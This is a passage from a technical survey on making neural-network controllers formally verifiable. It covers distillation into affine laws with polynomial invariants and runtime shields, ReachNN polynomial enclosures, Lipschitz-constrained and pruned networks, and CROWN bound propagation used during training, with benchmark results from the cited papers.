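The number of cells limits the size of system this approach can handle. On a simple linear system with two state variables, Sun and Shoukry needed 69 cells and just over a second to compute the reachable sets and transition graph. With ten variables, they needed 17,664 cells and 2.8 hours.

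### Distilling affine laws together with a proof

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, start from a trained neural controller. They distil it into one or more affine laws and prove each law safe with a polynomial like the E above:

1. Pick a start that no proof covers yet, and take a region around it. The first region is large enough to include all the starts.
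2. Fit an affine law to the network for starts in this region.
3. Search for a polynomial E, usually of degree 4 or less, that is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero at every start in the region, and never increases from one step to the next.
4. If the solver finds no such polynomial, halve the size of the region and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, store the law together with its invariant, the set of states where E ≤ 0. Use Z3 to check whether the stored invariants cover all the starts. If they don't, return to step 1.

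The fitting in step 2 does not need the network's weights. It starts with all coefficients at zero, nudges them in a random direction and its opposite, and runs both versions in simulation. It then moves the coefficients towards whichever version matched the network's actions more closely, after a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. As in DAgger, the comparison uses states that the student visits.

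An uncovered starting state, which Zhu and colleagues call a "counterexample", may still be safe. The search for E can fail because the law is unsafe or because no polynomial of the chosen degree works. The procedure may also keep halving the region forever without finding a proof, although it finished on all their benchmarks.

### A worked example with two laws

One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear spring with friction:

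dx/dt = y  dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The initial states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if the absolute value of x or y is 5 or more.

The first law that the procedure could prove safe was a = 0.39x − 1.41y. Substituting it into the plant gives dy/dt = −0.61x − 2.01y − x³, which is still a polynomial. The solver found an invariant of the form

20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + … + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0.

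At the initial state x = 2.249, y = 2, the left-hand side is about 1,130, so the proof does not cover this state. The procedure used the state to fit another law, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, with its own invariant. The polynomial in the new invariant is about −164 at the same state, so the new proof covers it. Together, the two invariants include all the initial states.

The finished program uses the first law wherever the first invariant holds and the second law elsewhere. A run that begins under the second law either stays in the second invariant or enters the first one and remains there. Both invariants exclude the unsafe states, so the program never reaches them.

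The program for an inverted pendulum needed three control laws. Two of them are nearly identical, −17.28η − 10.09ω and −17.34η − 10.74ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. Those two branches differ mostly in their invariants, which suggests that the split was more useful for the proof than for controlling the pendulum.

A neural teacher can help even when the final program is simple. Zhu and colleagues looked for an affine control law for a pendulum whose control action had to stay between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a suitable law directly, but imitating a neural network produced one quickly.

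### Using the program as a shield

Zhu and colleagues keep the network running and use the program as a shield, though the program could also replace the network. At each step, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. It allows the action if that state lies inside an invariant and otherwise substitutes the program's action.

In the one-variable example, the invariant is the range from −2 to 2. Suppose x is 1.9. If the network outputs u = −0.15, the next state would be 1.94, so the shield allows the action. If it outputs u = 0.1, the next state would be 2.19, so the shield replaces the action with the program's, −0.38, and x moves to 1.71. The state 2.19 is not unsafe, but there is no proof that the system would stay safe from there, so a shield can override actions that would have done no harm.

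They tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, running each 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, or five million decisions in all. The table shows six of them:

| System | Variables | Unsafe runs without the shield | Laws | Interventions | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.7% | 15 | 40 |
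| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 371 | 1 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

With the shield, none of the runs became unsafe. The program alone settled more slowly than the shielded network on all 15 systems, so the network was worth keeping. On seven systems the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The shield added 2% to 21% to the computing time, with a median of about 5%.

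Even on the filtered oscillator, the shield overrode fewer than 2% of decisions. Zhu and colleagues judged that 74% of those interventions prevented an unsafe action. They attribute the rest to the heavy penalty for unsafe states during fitting, which made the program more conservative and less like the network. On the platoon, every intervention happened in a state that was unsafe for the network. The network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so a single dangerous episode could cause many interventions.

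Raising the degree of E lets the invariant fit the safe region more closely, which usually means fewer interventions. For the pendulum and the self-driving car, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in under 30 seconds. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 for the car reduced interventions by only 4% and increased the extra computing time from 7% to 27%. Degree 8 was infeasible for the eight-car platoon. A general polynomial in 16 variables has 4,845 coefficients at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8.

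When the plant changes, building a new shield can be quicker than retraining the network. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 cm, and a network trained on the old pole then failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Building a new shield took four minutes, while training the network had taken at least 25. The new shield prevented all three failures with eight interventions.

The cart-pole proof bounds the pole's angle to 30 degrees and the cart's travel to 0.3 metres for unlimited time. This is a broader property than anyone proved for the cart-pole trees. But the proof applies to a model that advances in 0.01-second steps by Euler's method, which assumes that rates of change stay constant during each step. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear plants. The shield also relies on the model to predict the next state. To allow for the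 model's errors, Zhu and colleagues can add a bounded disturbance to the proof.

### Enclosing a network instead of replacing it

A polynomial can also help to prove something about the original network with no shield at all. For this, one needs a bound on the difference between the two at every state in the region, not just at sampled ones. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, describe a tool that computes such a bound, and they regard the process as a form of distillation for verification. The polynomial never controls anything. For each control step, the tool does the following:

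1. Put a box around the current reachable set.
2. Construct a polynomial P that approximates the network κ in this box.
3. Find an ε such that the network's output at every state s in the box lies between P(s) − ε and P(s) + ε.
4. Compute every state that the plant can reach if the control is P(s) plus any error up to ε.

The network's output is always one of the controls considered in step 4, so the computed set contains everything the real closed loop can do. A proof that this set avoids the unsafe region therefore applies to the original network. A simpler method gives the plant only the range of the network's outputs over the whole box, but this discards how the action depends on the state. When Huang and colleagues tried it on a two-variable system, the reachable set grew too large to be useful, while ReachNN proved that the system reaches its goal.

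ReachNN uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the network's outputs at a grid of points. With one input x between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree d is

P(x) = Σ κ(k/d)·C(d, k)·xᵏ·(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to d and C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. For example, let the network be a single ReLU unit, κ(x) = max(0, x − 0.5), and let d = 2. The outputs at 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 0 and 0.5, which gives P(x) = 0.5x². The largest difference between the two is 0.125, at x = 0.5, so ε = 0.125 would be ideal.

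To find a valid ε without knowing the answer in advance, the tool divides the box into cells and measures the difference between κ and P at the centre of each. It must then allow for what might happen between the centres. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the network, neither κ nor P can change by more than L times half the cell's diagonal between the centre and any other point in the cell. Together they can change by at most L times the whole diagonal. With m state variables and cells of widths w₁ to w_m, this gives

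ε = L·√(w₁² + … + w_m²) + the largest difference at any centre.

In the example, L = 1. With ten cells, ε is 0.100 + 0.101 = 0.201. With a hundred cells, it is about 0.133, which is close to the ideal.

### What a large Lipschitz constant costs

The first term of the bound grows in proportion to L, and Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019) show how much this matters in practice in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*. They trained several networks with very different Lipschitz constants to imitate the same optimal controller. The plant was dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u·x₂² − x₁, and the initial states filled a box 0.1 wide in each variable.

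Suppose ReachNN divides this box into 10 cells per side, so that each cell is 0.01 wide and has a diagonal of about 0.0141. The first term of ε is then 0.13 for a network with L = 9.34 and 5.5 for a network with L = 390. Reducing 5.5 to 0.13 would require cells about 42 times narrower in both directions, and therefore about 1,700 times as many samples.

With L = 9.34, ReachNN proved in 1,063 seconds that the system reaches its goal. With L = 100, it was inconclusive after 6,668 seconds. With L = 390, it was still inconclusive after 13 hours and only five control steps.

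This is largely due to the tool's sampling method. Sherlock, another tool, also encloses the network in a polynomial, but it bounds the error by solving an optimisation problem instead of sampling. It took 6 seconds on the same plant whether L was 8.3, 50 or 93.6. However, Sherlock accepts only ReLU networks, whereas ReachNN accepts any network with a known Lipschitz constant, including one that mixes different kinds of unit. If L is too large, retraining the network can also reduce it, though the proof then applies to the retrained network.

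### How the cost grows with dimension

The number of samples grows even faster with the number of state variables, m. To keep the first term of ε below δ in a box of width w, ReachNN divides each side into L·w·√m/δ cells, rounded up, so the number of samples is that count to the power m. With L = 9.34, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, two variables require about 18,000 samples and four require 1.2 billion. Twelve variables, as in the quadrotor, would require about 10³⁰.

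The polynomial also grows with the number of variables. With degree 3 in each variable, it has 16 coefficients for two variables, 256 for four and nearly 17 million for twelve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be efficient enough for networks with many inputs. Their benchmarks had at most four state variables, and on one ReLU network with four inputs their method took 7,842 seconds, while Sherlock took 33.

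Each sample is independent, so a graphics processor can evaluate many at once. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this in the tool's second version, ReachNN\*, which ran 7 to 422 times as fast as the first. The four-input network then took 1,126 seconds. The speedup helps with small systems, but even a 422-fold gain would not make 10³⁰ samples feasible.

*POLAR* avoids sampling the whole state space. Like Schilling and colleagues' tool for trees, it uses Taylor models, and it carries them through the network one layer at a time. It uses Bernstein polynomials only for the individual units, each of which applies a function of a single number. To limit the wrapping effect, it tracks the errors symbolically through the linear part of each layer. This makes it much more practical than ReachNN on small systems, but Tian and colleagues found that on the quadrotor with an ordinary network, it completed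 only two control steps in two hours. They computed 15 steps for their affine law in under 18 minutes.

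## Small neural networks with limited sensitivity to their inputs

A student neural network can be easier to verify than its teacher because it has fewer neurons or because its output changes less steeply as the state changes. The Lipschitz constant L measures this steepness. If two states are a distance d apart, the network's outputs for them differ by at most L·d.

A network's size does not determine its Lipschitz constant L. A single ReLU unit that computes max(0, 400x) has L = 400, while a network with thousands of neurons has L below 1 if its weights are small enough. Whether size or L matters more depends on the verification tool. SMT solvers and integer programs may have to consider each ReLU unit both on and off, so every extra unit can double their work. ReachNN only evaluates the network at sample points, so the number of units hardly affects it, but the number of samples it needs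 grows with L.

A large Lipschitz constant can make even a good controller hard to verify. For example, suppose a one-variable plant has next state 1.1x + u, and a tool tracks the ranges of x and u separately. Under the law u = −0.2x, a range of states of width w shrinks to 0.9w, but the tool computes 1.1w + 0.2w = 1.3w. The law u = −x is a better controller and shrinks the range to 0.1w, but the tool computes 1.1w + w = 2.1w. After ten steps, the computed range is about 14 times its original width under the first law and about 1,700 times under the second. Tools that track how u depends on x overestimate the range much less.

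### Bounding the constant from the weights

The norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU and tanh units have a slope of at most 1, so a layer of them has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W‖. For sigmoid units, whose slope is at most 1/4, the constant is at most ‖W‖/4. Each layer acts on the output of the one before, so the factors multiply. For a ReLU or tanh network with k layers of weights,

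L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_k‖.

This bound is quick to compute but can be very loose. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two units per hidden layer. The first layer computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose difference is x. Each later layer splits this difference the same way, so the network outputs x and its true constant is 1. With five hidden layers, the norms are √2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and √2, so the bound is 32. The bound assumes that every layer can stretch its input by the maximum amount, but here that would require both units in a layer to be on together, which never happens.

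A proof that uses a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant L is still valid, but it takes more computation. With two state variables, overestimating L by a factor of 32 makes ReachNN take about 1,000 times as many samples. Computing L exactly is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, as Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) note in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*.

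### Distilling towards a smaller constant

Fan and colleagues designed their distillation method after seeing how badly a large L affected ReachNN on their two-variable plant. They also tried Verisig, a tool that converts each tanh unit into a differential equation and does not explicitly use L. Verisig was inconclusive for all three networks they gave it, but its analysis covered 22 control steps for the network with L = 11.3, 14 for the one with L = 100 and only 5 for the one with L = 400.

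Sherlock, by contrast, succeeded equally quickly on every network it analysed. Fan and colleagues conclude that the sets grew mainly because of how the other tools approximate the network, not because the steeper controllers behaved worse. However, each tool analysed different networks, and none of Sherlock's had a constant as large as the 100 and 390 at which ReachNN was inconclusive.

Their student has exactly the same architecture as its teacher, so the distillation doesn't remove any neurons. This choice means that the student could in principle copy the teacher perfectly, and that any change in verification time comes from the weights. Training repeats these steps:

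1. Sample states from the whole state space and ask the teacher for its action in each.
2. Compute an imitation loss, the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, and a Lipschitz loss, (L − L_target)², with L taken from the product of norms.
3. Compute the gradient of each loss, g_imit and g_lip. A gradient points in the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way.
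4. If the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, use the direction that bisects it. The length of the step is the average of the two gradients' projections onto that direction.
5. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, use the imitation gradient minus the part that conflicts with the Lipschitz gradient.

The formula for step 5 is

g = g_imit − (g_imit·g_lip / ‖g_lip‖²)·g_lip.

(The paper prints the denominator without the square, but that version removes exactly the conflicting part only if g_lip has length 1.) For example, suppose the network has only two weights, with g_imit = (2, 0) and g_lip = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict, and the formula gives g = (1, 1). This is perpendicular to g_lip, so a small step reduces the imitation loss and leaves L almost unchanged.

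Once the imitation loss falls below a tolerance, the two gradients swap roles. In the example, the step becomes (0, 1), which lowers L without affecting imitation. The tolerance varies randomly between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value to keep training from getting stuck.

The bisector depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so the larger gradient cannot dominate the choice of direction. Adding the two losses would be simpler, but their sizes can differ enormously. For a network with L = 244 and a target of zero, the Lipschitz loss is about 60,000, while the tolerance for the imitation loss in the main experiment was 0.05.

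### A car that turns more gently

The main experiment uses a simulated car that moves at constant speed while the controller sets its turning rate. The car has to drive around a square obstacle in a corridor and be inside a target region at the 40th control step. It can start anywhere in a box 0.1 wide in each position coordinate and in heading. The teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, was trained on 1.3 million examples of an optimal controller's actions.

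The teacher's L was 244.3. ReachNN ran for 13 hours, but its computed set touched an obstacle at step 15, so the result was inconclusive. Fan and colleagues then distilled two students. With a target L of 100, the student reached L = 100.0, and ReachNN got to step 34 before its set touched a wall. With a target of zero, the student reached L = 13.1, and ReachNN verified the whole 40-step task in 78 minutes. Verisig was inconclusive on a similar set of tanh networks, even for one with L = 17.1.

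In simulation, all three controllers appeared to complete the task, but the student with L = 13.1 turned more slowly and passed closer to the square obstacle. Distillation made the proof possible but reduced the car's clearance, which matters if the real car doesn't quite match its model.

### Distilling several experts with disturbed inputs

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reduces L without computing it during training. It starts with several existing controllers, called experts, and uses reinforcement learning to train a network that weights each expert according to the current state. The combined controller outputs the weighted sum, clipped to the actuator's limits. This controller worked better than any single expert, but the tools of the time could not verify it, so *Cocktail* distills it into one network.

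During distillation, they disturb some of the states before showing them to the student. Each state variable shifts by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction appears to increase the student's error. The student still has to output the teacher's action for the original state, so it learns to give similar actions in neighbouring states. A penalty on large weights reduces the norms as well. The table compares this method with plain distillation from the same teacher:

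| | L, plain | L, Cocktail | Safe runs, plain | Safe runs, Cocktail | Safe under attack, plain | Safe under attack, Cocktail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 20.5 | 7.6 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Three-variable system | 12.1 | 7.1 | 97.6% | 99% | 91.6% | 98.2% |
| Cart-pole | 126.1 | 72.5 | 99% | 98.6% | 92.2% | 96% |

The percentages are estimates from 500 simulated starts. In the attacks, an adversary altered the measurements by 10% to 15% of their range. Without an attack, the differences are small, and on cart-pole they amount to two runs.

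For the oscillator, computing a set of states that the system never leaves took about 32 minutes for the Cocktail student and 11 hours for the plain one. For the three-variable system, the tool ran out of usable memory on the plain student after 12 of 15 control steps, but finished the proof for the Cocktail student within minutes. That proof covers a box of starting states with about one four-millionth of the volume from which Wang and colleagues drew starting states for their simulations. They report no proof for cart-pole.

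A small Lipschitz constant does not make a controller safe. One of the experts for the three-variable system was a polynomial with L = 0.72, by far the smallest constant in the experiment. It stayed safe from only 88.6% of starting states, the lowest share of any controller tested on that system.

### Building the limit into the network

A designer can also choose an architecture whose sensitivity cannot exceed a given limit L, whatever its weights. The simplest method, spectral normalisation, divides each weight matrix by its norm, so that the product of the norms is 1, and then multiplies the network's output by L. But the product of the norms is a loose bound on sensitivity, so the finished network's sensitivity may be much lower than L.

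Other layers waste less of the allowance. Cayley layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so that only the activation units can reduce sensitivity. The more flexible Sandwich layer has the form

g(x) = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where σ is the activation function, Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and A·Aᵀ + B·Bᵀ is the identity matrix. With a single unit, A and B are two numbers whose squares add up to 1. Ψ then cancels out of the slope, which is at most 2AB and therefore at most 1. Individual weight matrices in such a layer can have norms well above 1, because the guarantee applies to the layer as a whole.

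Barbara and colleagues trained networks of each kind by reinforcement learning to play Atari Pong from images:

| Network | Guaranteed limit on L | Largest L found by search | Score, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 738 | 20.1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 |
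| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 |

With a limit of 10, the spectrally normalised network lost nearly every point, while the Sandwich network played almost as well as the unconstrained one. A poor result under a tight limit may therefore come from how the network enforces the limit rather than from the limit itself. A close match between guaranteed and measured sensitivity doesn't ensure the best score either, since the Cayley network had the closest match at a limit of 10 but scored lower than the Sandwich network.

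The Sandwich network also withstood deliberate image disturbances more than ten times as large before losing. These results come from tests, and only the limit on L is guaranteed.

Imitation learning can use the same kind of limit on sensitivity. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) gives each layer of a cloned policy its own trainable limit, chosen so that the policy as a whole stays within a preset limit.

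### Using the limit in a stability proof

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, both as neural networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity to inputs. The networks start as imitations of a linear quadratic regulator and its Lyapunov function, and training then enlarges the region they can certify.

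The proof must show that certain functions are never negative over a region. The verifier divides the region into boxes and evaluates the function at the centre of each. If the value at the centre is 0.1 and the function's Lipschitz constant is 2, the function cannot be negative within 0.05 of the centre. The verifier must split any box that extends further. Limits on the layers also limit the function's curvature, which can allow much larger boxes. If the function is flat at the centre and its second derivative is at most 2, it cannot be negative within 0.32 of the centre. With four state variables, making the boxes that much wider would reduce the number needed by a factor of 1,600, though few boxes are this favourable.

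On a graphics processor, checking that the Lyapunov function decreases took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables, 13 seconds for cart-pole, 8 minutes for a six-variable quadrotor and 9.5 hours for an eight-variable robot arm. The SMT solver dReal had not finished checking cart-pole after four hours. For the pendulum, the certified region covered at least 72% of the state space considered, compared with 23% for the linear quadratic regulator. The proofs allow for a bounded disturbance and show that the system ends up near its target instead of exactly at it.

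Halving the limit on the arm's Lyapunov function reduced the time from 9.5 hours to 5.1. But such savings can be misleading, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by 0.5 halves its Lipschitz constant without changing what it proves. Wei and colleagues warn that if the numerical tolerance stays the same, some of the apparent speed-up comes from lower relative precision. A controller cannot be rescaled this way, since halving its output would halve the force on the plant, so they suggest giving the controller a looser limit when necessary.

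*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) also limits how insensitive a network can be to its inputs. Its Lyapunov function is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G multiplies every distance by a factor between μ and ν. This guarantees that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so the verifier doesn't have to check that condition. It also restricts the shape of any certified region V < c, because the farthest point on the boundary can be at most ν/μ times as far from the target as the nearest. If that ratio is close to 1, the region must be nearly round, which suits a system poorly when its safe starting states form a long, thin set. The controller is an ordinary ReLU network with no built-in limit on its sensitivity, and it is also first trained to imitate a linear quadratic regulator.

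### What a tight limit costs

Some tasks need an action that changes abruptly. The best policy for swinging up a pendulum applies full torque in one direction on one side of a boundary in the state space and reverses it on the other side. In the version Barbara and colleagues used, torque ranges from −1 to 1, so a network with Lipschitz constant L has to spread the reversal over a distance of at least 2/L in its inputs. This distance is 0.005 for L = 400, 0.5 for L = 4 and 0.67 for L = 3.

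Limiting the network's sensitivity to 4 barely reduced its performance in the pendulum experiment. Its return was −157, against −153 for the unconstrained network, and it kept the pendulum upright with a measurement delay of 0.1 seconds, which the unconstrained network could not do. Performance was clearly worse with a limit of 3. In Pong, a limit of 5 was also too strict, although more training might have helped.

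Limiting a student's sensitivity need not reduce its performance if the teacher it imitates already obeys the limit. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) describes students that imitate a linear quadratic regulator under different limits. As the limit rose to 0.51, the students lost less performance in normal operation but more under disturbances. From 0.51 on, the loss in normal operation stayed constant because the students could copy the regulator.

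The difficulty is greater if the teacher's output changes sharply with its input in only a few places. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that no single limit on sensitivity suits every region, so a global limit can rule out the best policy. Many designs also use the same limit in every direction. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots typically did this, mainly to reduce shaking.

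For some tasks, even a very loose limit on sensitivity is too restrictive. Suppose a car approaches a post and has to pass it on the left from some starts and on the right from others. If the plant and controller both have finite Lipschitz constants, a small enough change in the start causes only a small change in the car's position at any later time. So from some start between the two groups, the car must hit the post or never get past it. A decision tree can avoid this because its action can change abruptly between nearby states.

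### Removing layers before distillation

Limiting L does not help with a network that is too large for the available tools. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a program that changes the network's architecture. An engineer specifies which layers to drop, which to shrink, and where to remove connections that bypass a layer. R4V adjusts the remaining layers to fit together, then trains the new network to imitate the original.

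They applied it to DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. The ten properties they checked each concern a single image: if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, the steering angle has to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one. They wanted a student with a mean squared error below 0.01 relative to the teacher, for which the tool Neurify could settle each property in under three hours:

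| Layers removed | Neurons | Error relative to the teacher | Neurify's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 inconclusive |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 inconclusive, 1 timed out |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| All but one computing layer | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved in seconds |

Removing 1.5% of the neurons turned ten inconclusive results into ten proofs. The network with 77,933 neurons was harder to verify than the one with 81,405, so the number of neurons is only a rough guide to difficulty. The two students have the same depth but different types of layer, and retraining also gave them different weights.

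An error of 0.008 is less impressive than it sounds, since the teacher has the same error relative to the recorded steering angles. The second network in the table is the better choice. Shriver and colleagues dropped several layers from DroNet, a drone controller with over 475,000 neurons, and shrank its input image to 10 by 10 pixels. The verifier Planet still ran out of time or memory on 17 of 20 properties.

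### Splitting one network into several

In *MAGNets*, Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) replace a policy network with several tiny ones. They first train the original network, the teacher, with an extra layer of a few units just before its output. Each tiny network then learns to reproduce the value of one unit in that layer, and the teacher's output weights combine these values into an action. For mountain car, four networks with 16 neurons each feed three linear formulas, one for each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest result.

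On 16 standard tasks, the groups of small networks had on average about 11% as many parameters as their teachers, and most came within 5% of the teacher's return. On cart-pole, a group of two four-neuron networks earned the full return of 500. The half-cheetah group scored 4,570, compared with its teacher's 4,807. The largest loss was on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, where the return fell from −61.6 to −76.8.

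They also used DAgger to train a single network the size of one member of the group. It scored only 97 on cart-pole and did worse than the group on 14 of the 16 tasks. Because this network usually had only a fraction of the group's neurons, the comparison doesn't show whether splitting a network is better than training one network of the same total size.

To verify a policy, Dey and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and use Sherlock to find the range of each tiny network's output in every box. They combine these ranges to find which actions the policy might choose. When they divided mountain car's state space into 252 boxes, most boxes had a single possible action, and the others needed further splitting.

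Analysing the networks separately takes little compute but loses information. Suppose one action's score is M and another's is M − 0.1, where M is the output of one of the networks and lies between 0 and 1. The first action always scores higher, but the ranges of the two scores overlap, so this check cannot rule out the second. The check also covers only one decision at a time, and a closed-loop proof would have to follow all the networks and the plant together.

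### Networks of logical formulas

A network can also be simple because its neurons compute logic instead of arithmetic. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues first turn the state into yes-or-no inputs such as "x = 3" or "y ≤ 5". Each neuron in the next layer combines some of these inputs with "and" or "or". A final layer adds weighted results to give each action a score, and the policy takes the permitted action with the highest score. A Lipschitz constant is not very informative about such a network, because its scores can jump whenever one input flips.

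Logical operations have no useful gradient, so training computes the true logical values but adjusts the weights with the gradients of smooth approximations. The students imitated neural teachers on 26 planning tasks, in which an action can have several possible outcomes. Some students learned only which action the teacher chose, while others learned the teacher's score for every action. To verify them, Putrich and colleagues used policy predicate abstraction, the method that groups states by yes-or-no conditions and looks for an unsafe path between groups, with a limit of 24 hours per policy:

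| Policy | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that reached a failure | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Students of the teacher's choices | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Students of the teacher's scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Verification finished far more often for the students than for their teachers, but usually by showing that the students were unsafe. Distillation may not have introduced the faults, since random simulation found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 teachers whose verification timed out. Verification was also faster for some safe policies. One proof took 43 seconds for the student, while verifying its teacher took more than six hours.

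Students trained on the teacher's scores were provably safe more often than those trained only on its choices, possibly because scores contain information about how bad an unsafe action is. But the small logical networks often could not reproduce the scores accurately, and many of them failed to reach their goals.

The choice of yes-or-no inputs greatly affected the size of the formulas. The students in the table use conditions from the task's description, such as the requirements for taking an action. When Putrich and colleagues instead gave the network a separate input for every possible value of every variable, the average formula grew from 6 conditions to 47 for students of choices and from 8 to 65 for students of scores. Timeouts also rose, from 14 to 19 and from 10 to 21 respectively.

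## Training the controller against the verifier

If an engineer verifies a controller only after distilling it, the proof may fail just because the verifier's bounds are too loose, and ordinary retraining does not tighten them. The engineer can instead run the verifier during training and adjust the controller's weights to tighten the bounds directly. A Lipschitz penalty also makes a network easier to bound, but it does not depend on the plant or the property to be proved.

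Training the controller against the verifier by gradient descent requires the verifier's output to have a gradient with respect to the controller's weights. An SMT solver returns a proof or a counterexample, and neither measures how much a small change in the weights would move the controller toward a proof. Bound propagation produces a number that changes gradually with the weights, so training can adjust the weights to improve it.

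### Bounds with a gradient

CROWN, the method at the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN, encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. Two neurons are enough to show how. Take again the plant whose next state is 1.1x + u, with x between −1 and 1, and a controller with

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

This is a roundabout way of computing u = −0.5x, so the next state is really 0.6x and lies between −0.6 and 0.6.

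The crudest method passes ranges forward. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next state lies between −1.6 and 1.6. This range is too wide to prove even that x stays between −1 and 1.

CROWN keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. If the input z of a ReLU unit ranges from a negative number l to a positive number r, the unit's output is never above the straight line that joins its values at l and r. It is never below the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, this gives

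0.5x ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound on u, it uses the lower line for h₁, which has a negative weight, and the upper line for h₂. This gives u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25, and the same steps with the lines swapped give u ≥ −0.5x − 0.25. Adding 1.1x puts the next state between 0.6x − 0.25 and 0.6x + 0.25, so it is within 0.85 of zero. This proves that x stays between −1 and 1.

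With α = 0, the bound is 1.1 and the proof fails, while α = 1 happens to give the exact answer, 0.6. α,β-CROWN can search for good values of α. It can also split the range of x at zero, so that each neuron is always on or always off within each half and the bounds become exact. Repeatedly splitting the boxes that remain undecided is called branch and bound.

In a deeper network, CROWN substitutes lines layer by layer until it reaches the input. It first needs the range of each hidden unit's input, which it can get by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient.

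Replacing both 0.5s in the output formula with a weight w shows where the gradient comes from. With α = 0.5, the bound on the next state is 1.1 − 0.5w for any w between 0 and 1.1. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the bound from 0.85 to 0.80. Training on the bound alone would raise w to 1.1, where the controller brings every state to zero in one step. The computed bound is still 0.55 there, so training against a loose bound can find a good controller without making the bound tight.

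### A training loop with no teacher

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, use these bounds as the entire training signal. Their main example is a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with two position coordinates and a heading. The controller sets its speed and turning rate. The vehicle starts near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each variable, and has to reach a region around (7, 7) without touching two obstacles. The controller has three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 ReLU units and starts with random weights. Each iteration does the following:

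1. Use CROWN to compute a box that contains every state the vehicle can be in after one step. Start again from that box, and continue for 24 steps.
2. Compute penalties for the volume of overlap between the boxes and the obstacles, for the distance from each box's centre to the goal, and for the volume of the boxes themselves. Overlap with the goal region earns a bonus.
3. Add these up, compute the gradient with respect to the controller's weights, and adjust the weights.
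4. Check whether the boxes meet the specification. Stop if they do, or if the iterations run out.

If no box overlaps an obstacle, the vehicle is provably safe for those 24 steps. Starting again from a box at every step makes the wrapping effect severe, but training finds a controller for which even this crude method works.

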